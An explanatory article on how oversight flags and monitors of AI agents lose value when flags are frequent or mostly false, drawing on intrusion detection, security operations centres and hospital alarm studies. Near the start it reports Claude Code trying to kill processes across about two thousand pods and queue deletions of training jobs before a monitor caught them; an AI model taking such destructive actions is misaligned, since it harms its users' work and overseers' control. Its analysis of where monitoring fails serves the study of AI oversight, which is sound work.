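# When Oversight Flags Become Too Common to Be Informative

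## What does a flag tell a reviewer, and how can it stop telling anything?

In the oversight of AI systems, a flag is any signal that marks a case for attention, such as an alert, a warning, a request for approval or a label. Companies and public bodies rely on flags because AI systems act and write far faster than people can read, so a person or program has to pick out the cases that need human review. A flag is useful only if it changes what its recipient believes or does, and it can stop doing so as flags multiply. This problem is older than today's AI. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, the software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Physicians face the same problem when they test for uncommon diseases, and much of the vocabulary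 for it comes from medicine and network security.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software for its user, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The agent also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Such a check is a monitor, meaning a program (often itself an AI model) that reads an AI system's actions or reasoning and raises flags. In Claude Code's manual mode, the flag is an approval request. The software stops before a command and asks the user to allow it, and users approve 97% of these requests. Another kind of flag is the content label, such as a notice under a picture on a social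 network saying that AI made it.

Each of these flags is meant to detect a specific property, such as whether an action is harmful, whether the user would refuse a command, or whether an image is AI-made. Anyone judging a flag's accuracy has to judge it against that same property. A label could identify AI-made images perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether an image is misleading, since people also make misleading pictures with cameras and harmless ones with AI. The label may therefore be far less accurate for a viewer who treats it as a warning of falsehood.

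### Three monitors

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 runs, each a single task from start to finish, and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, is then 1%. Monitor A flags 90 of the harmful runs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its flag rate, the share of all runs it flags, is 1.89%. Its true positive rate, the share of harmful runs it flags, is 90%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, is 90 out of 189, or 48%.

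People easily confuse the true positive rate with precision because both divide the same 90 runs, but by different totals. Habibzadeh writes in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (2025) that most clinicians misinterpret the true positive rate, which medicine calls sensitivity. It gives the chance that a sick patient tests positive, while the clinician wants the chance that a patient with a positive test is sick. Precision is also called the "positive predictive value" in medicine and the "Bayesian detection rate" in some writing on network security. The term "false alarm rate" is more confusing because it has two meanings. For Monitor A, it is 1% if it means the share of harmless runs that get a flag, and 52% if it means the share of flags that are false. Erbacher notes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that Axelsson used it for the false positive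 rate, and adds that the field still lacks a clear understanding of what a low rate entails.

Suppose two monitors, B and C, flag nearly everything. Each flags 9,504 harmless runs, but B flags all 100 harmful runs while C flags 96.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged, of 100 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
| Harmless runs flagged, of 9,900 | 99 | 9,504 | 9,504 |
| Flag rate | 1.89% | 96.04% | 96% |
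| True positive rate | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 48% | 1.04% | 1% |
| Harmful share of unflagged runs | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |

B and C differ by four runs in 10,000. Those four runs matter a good deal, but someone who looked only at the flag rate would think B and C were interchangeable.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A base rate of 1% therefore means odds of 1 to 99 that a run picked at random is harmful. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged run is harmful (the upright bar reads "given"):

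P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag)

The same rule, with "harmless" in place of "harmful", gives the chance that a flagged run is harmless. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(flag), which is the flag rate, and leaves the odds form:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before it × P(flag | harmful) / P(flag | harmless)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For Monitor A it is 90% over 1%, or 90. A flag therefore changes the odds of harm from 1 to 99 to 90 to 99, a probability of 48%, which matches the result from the counts. For Monitor B the ratio is 100% over 96%, about 1.04, so a flag raises the probability of harm only from 1% to 1.04%. For Monitor C the ratio is exactly 1, so the probability stays at the base rate and the reviewer learns nothing from the flag.

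Precision depends on the base rate, which the likelihood ratio does not include. Habibzadeh gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which has a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 7%, so its likelihood ratio is about 10. If 80% of 80-year-old men have prostate cancer, a positive result raises an 80-year-old man's chance of having it to about 97%. For a 25-year-old, whose prior chance is perhaps 0.5%, the same result leaves the chance below 5%.

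The same is true of AI monitors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 200, though this is a rough figure because so few dangerous actions were tested. About two in three flags would be correct if one action in a hundred were dangerous, but only about one in six if one action in a thousand were. Benchmark designers set the base rate far above that of any deployment, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, so a monitor's precision on a benchmark doesn't predict its precision in use. Even the true and false positive rates may shift somewhat between settings. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which tests for more common conditions had higher false positive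 rates but almost the same true positive rates.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the "weight of evidence", and *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) describes its history and uses. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Odds of 1 to 99 are 6.63 bits below even odds. A flag from Monitor A adds 6.49 bits, so a flagged run is still slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. A flag from Monitor B adds 0.06 bits.

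The absence of a flag can also be evidence, and Monitors B and C differ in how strong that evidence is. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of harmful runs without a flag divided by the share of harmless runs without one. It is about 0.1 for Monitor A, 0 for Monitor B and 1 for Monitor C. The medical paper *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that a ratio of 0 excludes the condition and a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value. Monitor B leaves 396 runs unflagged, all harmless, so a reviewer can set them aside. Monitor C leaves 400 unflagged, of which 4 are harmful, the same 1% as among the runs it flags.

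Doctors use very sensitive tests to rule out disease, the same way one would use Monitor B. Benish works through a study of 1,057 patients, 18% of whom had a blood clot in a deep vein. A negative blood test for the protein D-dimer lowered the chance of a clot to 5%, and adding a low score on a clinical checklist lowered it to 0.9%.

Relying on unflagged cases is riskier than the example suggests, because the example assumes that Monitor B misses nothing. A real monitor that had caught 100 out of 100 known harmful runs could still miss as many as 3% of harmful runs (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If Monitor B missed 3% and everything else stayed the same, 3 of the 399 unflagged runs (0.75%) would be harmful, which is hardly better than the base rate. When a monitor flags almost everything, its few unflagged cases are informative only if its true positive rate is extremely close to 100%.

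Some real tools work like Monitor C. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. Safe and dangerous commands both trigger these requests, so the appearance of a request doesn't help the user tell them apart. The user has to read the command to judge whether it is dangerous.

A flag of this kind can also earn a respectable score. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can read the opening steps of an agent's run and predict whether it will end in an unethical act. Half of its 1,000 runs do. It grades monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 50%, a true positive rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B, averaged exactly 0.667, so they may have been flagging every run. The much larger gpt-oss-120B averaged only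 0.455. But at the 8% base rate the researchers assumed, nine in ten of its flags were correct, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 100. Its F1 was lower than a constant alarm's because it missed many unethical runs, even though its flags were much more informative.

### Mutual information

A monitor has one likelihood ratio for a flag and another for the absence of a flag. To sum up both in a single number, Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, turn to information theory. The starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy in bits is

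H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The question whether a run is harmful, at a base rate of 1%, has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, since anyone who always answers "no" will be right 99 times in 100. Mutual information is the average amount by which this uncertainty falls once one knows whether the run has a flag:

I = H(before) − [P(flag) × H(after a flag) + P(no flag) × H(after no flag)]

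Monitor A flags 1.89% of runs. Flagged runs have a 48% chance of harm and an entropy of 0.998 bits, while the other 98.11% have a 0.1% chance of harm and an entropy of 0.012 bits. The weighted average is 0.030 bits, and subtracting it from the initial 0.081 bits leaves about 0.05 bits of mutual information per run. For Monitor B, flagged runs have an entropy of 0.0835 bits and unflagged runs have none. The weighted average is 0.0802 bits, which leaves about 0.0006 bits per run. For Monitor C, the chance of harm is 1% with or without a flag, so the mutual information is 0.

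A flag from Monitor A makes a reviewer much more uncertain about the flagged run, from 0.08 bits to nearly 1, because a run that was almost certainly harmless now has close to even odds of being harmful. Uncertainty still falls on average, because the thousands of unflagged runs are now more likely to be harmless. Runs with near-even odds are also good ones to send to a human reviewer, who can determine whether they are harmful.

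Gu and colleagues divide the mutual information by the original entropy, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Monitor A removes about 63% of the uncertainty by that measure, Monitor B removes 0.7%, and Monitor C removes none.

Mutual information is a good test of whether a flag is informative, but a less good test of whether it is worth having, because it ignores what is at stake. As Benish points out, news that a patient with an even chance of survival has died contains as much information as the result of a coin toss. Monitor A leaves 10 harmful runs unflagged, while Monitor B leaves none. If one missed run could be ruinous and reviewers had time to read the 9,604 runs B flags, they might reasonably prefer B despite its tiny score, though it would let them skip only 396 of the 10,000 runs.

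Many monitors compute a score and raise a flag when it passes a threshold. The flag loses information because it looks the same whether the score barely passed or was extreme. Benish calculates this loss for a medical test where 20% of patients have the condition and the average scores of the sick and the healthy are one standard deviation apart. The full score provides 0.106 bits per patient. A positive or negative result provides 0.071 bits, about a third less, even with the best possible threshold.

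### Common flags and uninformative flags

A common flag can still be informative, because the flag rate cancelled out of the odds form of Bayes' rule. Monitor C's 96% flag rate alone therefore doesn't show that it is useless. If AI made 96% of the images on a website, and a label marked all of those and no others, the label would have the same flag rate as Monitor C. Yet it would raise the probability that an image was AI-made from 96% to 100%, and its absence would lower that probability from 96% to zero. The mutual information would be 0.24 bits per image, nearly five times that of Monitor A. Conversely, a monitor that flagged one run in a thousand at random would be uninformative despite its low flag rate.

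A flag is evidence of a real problem only if it is more frequent in real cases than in harmless ones. If it were less frequent in real cases, it would be a sign of safety. Monitor C flags 96% of each group, so its flags don't help a reviewer tell them apart. Monitor B flags 100% of real cases and 96% of harmless ones, and all of its value comes from that small difference.

Still, people have some reason to be suspicious of common flags. Precision equals the base rate times the true positive rate, divided by the flag rate. Since the true positive rate cannot exceed 100%, a flag can multiply the probability of the property by at most one over the flag rate. A flag on half of all cases can at best double that probability. A flag on 96% of cases can raise it by at most about 4% of its former value, so with a base rate of 1%, precision can be at most 1.04%. Monitor B already reaches that limit,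 so its flags can become more precise only if it flags fewer cases. As a flag becomes more common, any information it carries shifts from the flagged cases to the unflagged ones, which is of little help to reviewers who look only at flagged cases.

### Five ways in which flags lose value

Likelihood ratios and mutual information describe a flag when a monitor raises it. Its value also depends on the people who receive it and on the motives of those who decide which cases to flag. Five separate problems can therefore lead to the complaint that there are too many flags, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

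1. The flag fires regardless of the facts. This is the condition of Monitor C, and no amount of care on the reviewer's part can draw information out of a likelihood ratio of 1.

2. The thing sought is rare. Even an accurate monitor may then raise mostly false flags, since a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates.

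3. Reviewers stop attending. The flags may be as accurate as ever, but each one uses up some attention and nudges its reader towards approving by reflex, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026).

4. The queue exceeds reviewer capacity, the number of cases that a reviewer can examine in a period without a fall in quality; *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expects this where AI agents work faster than the people overseeing them. Some flags then get no decision at all, however good they are, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, call the share of such cases the "uninvestigated rate".

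5. Those who raise flags do so to protect themselves. A team that expects blame for a missed case and none for a needless flag has a motive to flag nearly everything, whatever it believes about the case in hand.

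## Why are most flags false when the thing sought is rare?

Suppose a company uses Monitor A, which has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, on a million agent runs. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful runs and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful runs and 9,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, compared with 48% when one run in 100 is harmful.

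The monitor is as good as before. A flag still multiplies the odds of harm by 90, but the odds now start at 1 to 9,999 and only reach 90 to 9,999. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and that 1% is about a hundred times the number of harmful runs. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flags for each harmful run found.

### The false positive rate that a given precision requires

With b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and p for precision, Bayes' rule gives

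p = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Solving for f gives the false positive rate that a chosen precision requires:

f = t × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

The fraction b / (1 − b) is the odds of harm before a flag, and (1 − p) / p is the number of false flags accepted for each real one. For a precision of 50% that number is 1, so f = 0.9 × 1/9,999, or about 0.009%. Counting gives the same answer, since 90 real flags allow 90 false ones among 999,900 harmless runs.

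| Precision | False positive rate required | False flags per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1% | 9,999 |
| 10% | 0.081% | 810 |
| 50% | 0.009% | 90 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 10 |

Catching more of the harmful runs makes little difference to precision. If Monitor A caught all 100, its precision would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. If it still missed ten but produced a tenth as many false flags, its precision would rise to 8.3%.

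A false positive rate of 0.009% is also hard to demonstrate. If a monitor raises no false flags in n harmless runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so a developer would need about 33,000 harmless runs with no false flags. The 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic's test were too few to confirm a rate this low.

### Many checks in one run

So far each run has had one check. Many monitors check every step an agent takes, and each check is another chance of a false flag. If the false positive rate is f per step and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of n steps gets at least one false flag is

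1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless run of 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. It would then flag about 394,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. To flag only 0.009% of them, it would have to make no more than one false flag in about 5.6 million steps. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's classifier, which on the same assumption would put at least one false flag in a third of harmless sessions of 100 actions.

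False flags within a run may well not be independent. An agent whose job is to replace old passwords handles credentials at step after step, and a monitor that wrongly flags this as theft once will probably do so again. Such clustering changes how many runs have false flags, but not the average number per run, which is still 0.5 for 500 steps at 0.1% each. If false flags came in bursts of ten, about 5% of harmless runs would have any. If the monitor always flagged either all 500 steps of a run or none of them, only 0.1% of harmless runs would have flags, with 500 each. At the other extreme, if no run ever had more than one false flag, 50% of harmless runs would have one.

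Misses can cluster too. A monitor that misses a harmful step 10% of the time would miss both of two harmful steps only 1% of the time if the misses were independent. If it misses both for the same reason, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the second check would not improve the chance of catching the harm.

A reviewer also needs to know which step raised the flag. Suppose each harmful run contains one harmful step, which the monitor flags 90% of the time. A flag on a particular step then has a likelihood ratio of 900. But 94% of harmful runs and 39% of harmless ones have at least one flag, so knowing only that a run was flagged gives a likelihood ratio of just 2.4. Identifying the step leaves the reviewer less to read, but almost all flags would still be false. Only 100 of the 500 million steps are harmful, so the 90 true flags would be mixed in with about 500,000 false ones.

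### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The choice of unit also matters in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the journal version of his earlier paper. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that write a million audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. He treated every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

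If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day and its precision is 66%. With a true positive rate of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision is 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

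Axelsson then compared his required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests. Several detectors had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He was cautious about that result, partly because the testers had used simulated traffic. They had varied the attacks between training and testing, but apparently not the harmless traffic, so the detectors were not tested on unfamiliar harmless behaviour.

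He also expected the problem to persist because faster computers would write more records without a matching rise in intrusions. His weakest assumption was the base rate, which he called subjective and wanted others to measure.

### What security operations centres see

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts from the security operations centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and responds to attacks. The team's network monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. The researchers could link 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, to successful attacks.

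Not all of the other 99.99% were false. Failed attacks caused 27% of the alerts, another 49% came from harmless activity that did match a detection rule, and the researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. The precision of these alerts is about 0.01% if the thing sought is a successful break-in, and at least 27% if it is any hostile act. Axelsson had assumed two attempted intrusions a day. This centre had about 6,800 alerts a day from failed attacks alone, but the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from only three attacks in 578 days of data.

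One of those three attacks produced 1,101 of the alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into a database through an account with no password, then used the machine to scan and attack others. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst cut the machine off at 7:11. The centre had 17,839 alerts that day, 94% of them unrelated to the attack. Without this attack, the share of alerts linked to successful attacks would have been about one in a million.

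Clustering made the alerts on this machine easy to notice. It had 1,100 in a four-hour period, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine, whereas a single alert would not have stood out. The harmless alerts also clustered. Three recurring causes accounted for about 94% of those that Yang and colleagues could explain: outside testers whom the centre had engaged to probe its defences, failures of the logging system, and websites with outside addresses that ran on the centre's own machines. A few well-chosen exceptions could therefore remove millions of harmless alerts, which would be impossible if they were scattered at random.

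Software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, mostly by blocking their source. That left nearly 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked every day, each would have about 1,500 alerts, or one every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Even with this many alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 produced no relevant network alert.

These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues warn against applying them to every organisation. Such field data are scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working centres. They consider the low base rate a main cause of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to flags because there are too many or they are too often false. But they cite the same Illinois measurement for the base rate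 in practice, so their survey does not independently confirm it.

Analysts' estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres for *99% False Positives*. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false and said that analysts still had to look at them.

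In the interviews, the analysts distinguished two things that people call false positives. A false alarm occurs when nothing relevant to security has happened. A "benign trigger" occurs when the rule correctly finds what it was written to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java may be accurate at a company that keeps the old version on purpose. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. They relied on what analysts told them and did not count alerts, but the 49% in Illinois is consistent with their conclusion. A high share of benign triggers may also explain why participants in an earlier interview study of 18 staff did not regard false positives as a serious problem.

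The two can be hard to tell apart. One analyst had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Each sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data. The rule had matched the words it was written to match, but the sale was not a security event.

False alarms and benign triggers have different remedies. A more accurate detector would reduce false alarms, but it would still report old versions of Java. Suppressing benign triggers requires knowing what the organisation has chosen to allow. The same would be true of a monitor that flags every file an AI agent deletes. It might detect every deletion correctly, even if users had asked for nearly all of them.

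### The Target breach

In 2013 the American retailer Target received correct alerts about an attack and failed to stop it. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the events from press and expert accounts. Thieves entered the network with credentials they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to move stolen card data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. A detection system from the company FireEye reportedly raised urgent alerts each time. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

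Target's security team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts on 30 November and sent them to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Businessweek reporting cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. The thieves began extracting data on 2 December. FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had not allowed it to. The company learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. The thieves took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers.

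There is little evidence that Target's alerts were lost in the noise, though people often cite it as such a case. In a statement quoted by the Star Tribune, the company said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told a hearing in March 2014 that Target's systems logged over a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred events for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). A staffed centre can manage a few hundred events a day.

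These statements don't explain why Target's team judged the alerts as it did. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, and they note that distrust of alarms leads most centres to avoid automatic responses. Low precision would then be part of the cause, but Mulligan didn't say how many of the daily events were false. Another explanation appears in a document described in the credit union association NAFCU's coverage of the litigation, which alleges that Target ignored alerts on five dates and delayed its response because of Cyber Monday, a major day for online sales.

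### When low precision is acceptable

A company may reasonably accept a monitor whose flags are almost all false if missing a harmful run could do serious harm. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, Monitor A's 10,089 flags would take about 840 hours to review, or a little over nine hours for each harmful run found. Those hours are worth spending if a harmful run could destroy months of work or expose millions of customers' data. Weighing review time against the harm from misses can also help the company choose a threshold.

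This argument only works if someone examines every flag. If the reviewers have only 200 hours, they can read 2,400 flags. If they can't tell which to read first, they will find about 21 of the 100 harmful runs. The combined true positive rate of the monitor and its reviewers is then about 21%, even though the monitor's own rate is still 90%. A more sensitive monitor could lower the combined rate. If it caught all 100 harmful runs but flagged 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers would find only about 12 harmful runs in the same 200 hours. An automated second check could help by removing some of the false flags before people read them.

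Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre judged 83% of real alarms from their own workplace correctly, though they could seldom give a correct justification. Suppose reviewers were right about 83% of Monitor A's real flags and 83% of its false ones. After reading all 10,089, they would report 75 harmful runs and 1,700 harmless ones, and dismiss 15 harmful runs as safe. The two rates may well differ in practice, and 12 people are a small sample. Still, a reviewer, like a monitor, is an imperfect test applied to rare cases. At Target, by the company's own account, reviewers examined a correct alert and set it aside.

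## Do people pay less attention when flags are frequent and usually false?

People often respond less to flags that are frequent and usually false. They do so for several reasons, but researchers tend to call all of them "alert fatigue". In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to medical staff and found that only one gave a working definition of the term. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts. By that measure, a hospital with many alerts would have alert fatigue even if its staff read every one.

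At least four things could explain why people respond less to flags that are frequent and usually false. Discounting occurs when people learn how often a flag is wrong and give it less weight. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can occur even if the stimulus is always right. Workload also matters, because people with too much to do will skip or skim flags they would otherwise examine. The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss targets because they are rare, and it affects even people who look at every case.

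| Explanation | What weakens the response | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | A low share of correct flags | More precise flags |
| Habituation | Repetition of the same flag | A rest, or a new appearance |
| Workload | Too many tasks for the time available | Fewer tasks or more time |
| Low-prevalence effect | Few real cases among those examined | A higher share of real cases |

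Discounting and the low-prevalence effect are hard to tell apart because a low share of real cases causes both. It helps to know what reviewers looked at, since someone who discounts flags leaves them unopened or dismisses them at a glance, while the low-prevalence effect makes reviewers miss real cases that they did examine. Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing how often doctors dismiss each type of alert. Fatigue is a plausible cause if the rates are similar, but if they differ, the doctors may be judging the alerts, though perhaps badly.

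### False alarms in the laboratory

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He warned volunteers to expect an electric shock, then cancelled it. When he repeated the threat, they showed weaker bodily signs of fear, such as a smaller change in heart rate. This could mean that they believed the threat less (discounting) or that they had got used to it (habituation). People who are less afraid may also still act on a warning.

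In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and measured how often they responded to alarms that sounded while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to either all of the alarms or none. This is good evidence that people discount alarms that are often false.

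Giving less weight to an unreliable alarm is reasonable, but matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor way to do it. Suppose that responding to an alarm takes effort worth c, that responding to a true alarm prevents harm worth h, and that a share p of alarms are true. Someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should respond to all of them if p × h is greater than c, and to none if it is smaller. If 25% of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than four times the effort. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms instead will catch, on average, only a quarter of the true ones.

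If reviewers opened a random share of Monitor A's flags equal to its precision, they would miss most of the harmful runs. At a base rate of 1%, they would open 48% of the flags and find 43% of the harmful runs. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would open 0.9% of the flags and find less than 1% of the harmful runs. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that were so rarely true, and real reviewers can often tell which flags look serious.

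In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked how unreliable an automated aid can be before people do better without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to help at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

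Reliability here is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including the harmless cases it leaves alone, so this should not be read as a minimum precision for flags. At a base rate of 1%, Monitor A classifies 98.9% of runs correctly, and a monitor that never raised a flag would classify 99% correctly.

The 70% figure is also uncertain. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using effect sizes and a somewhat different set of 12 studies. It estimated the crossover at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid had lowered performance, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, there would have been no crossover to estimate.

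Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. In one visual search study, only 23% of the alerts were correct, yet people did much better with them than without. In a flight study, 56% of the alerts were correct, but students did much worse on a secondary task when they had the alerts. The students had to fly an aircraft at the same time, while the searchers had no other task. But the flight aid also wrongly flagged 80% of harmless cases, compared with 25% for the search aid, so workload may explain only part of the difference.

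People can also discount unreliable flags too little. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Missing rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches of mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and driving scenes, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe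 trials* (2026) notes.

The searchers cannot have missed these targets because they discounted flags, since they had no flags. Time pressure is also an unlikely explanation. In older vigilance experiments, people had to catch brief signals, but in screening tasks the image stays in view until the searcher moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out.

Researchers still dispute why people miss rare targets. One proposal is that people get used to answering "no target" and begin to do so too quickly, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes as the explanation in some circumstances. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target. They concluded from 60 participants that wandering attention was the main reason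 for the misses.

The results of seven earlier attempted remedies make more sense if both explanations are partly right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was to include bursts of trials with many targets, in which the searchers learned whether they had been right. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to answer "yes". Later studies have tried placing known targets among the real cases.

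For a reviewer who sees only flagged cases, the prevalence of real cases is the precision of the flags. Monitor A's flags are therefore close to the easier condition in the baggage experiment when 1% of runs are harmful, and close to the harder one when 1 in 10,000 are. If reviewers missed harmful runs at the same rates as Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed their targets, they would overlook about 6 of 90 flagged harmful runs at the higher base rate and 27 of 90 at the lower. Reading an agent's run is a different task from searching an image, so these numbers only suggest how large the effect might be. But low precision could make reviewers less accurate even when they have enough time to examine every flag.

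### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive-care alarms are the best-known case of alert fatigue, partly because of a death that the American press publicised in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but none of the staff working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of one of six heart-rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false.

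A single patient accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven available recordings, and the software often failed to detect the heartbeat. At least 80% of the remaining alarms were also false. Another patient averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Many of these occurred because a persistent irregular rhythm kept the heart rate just above the default limit, which a nurse could have raised.

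Many of the true alarms did not call for treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes, all of them life-threatening, lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment.

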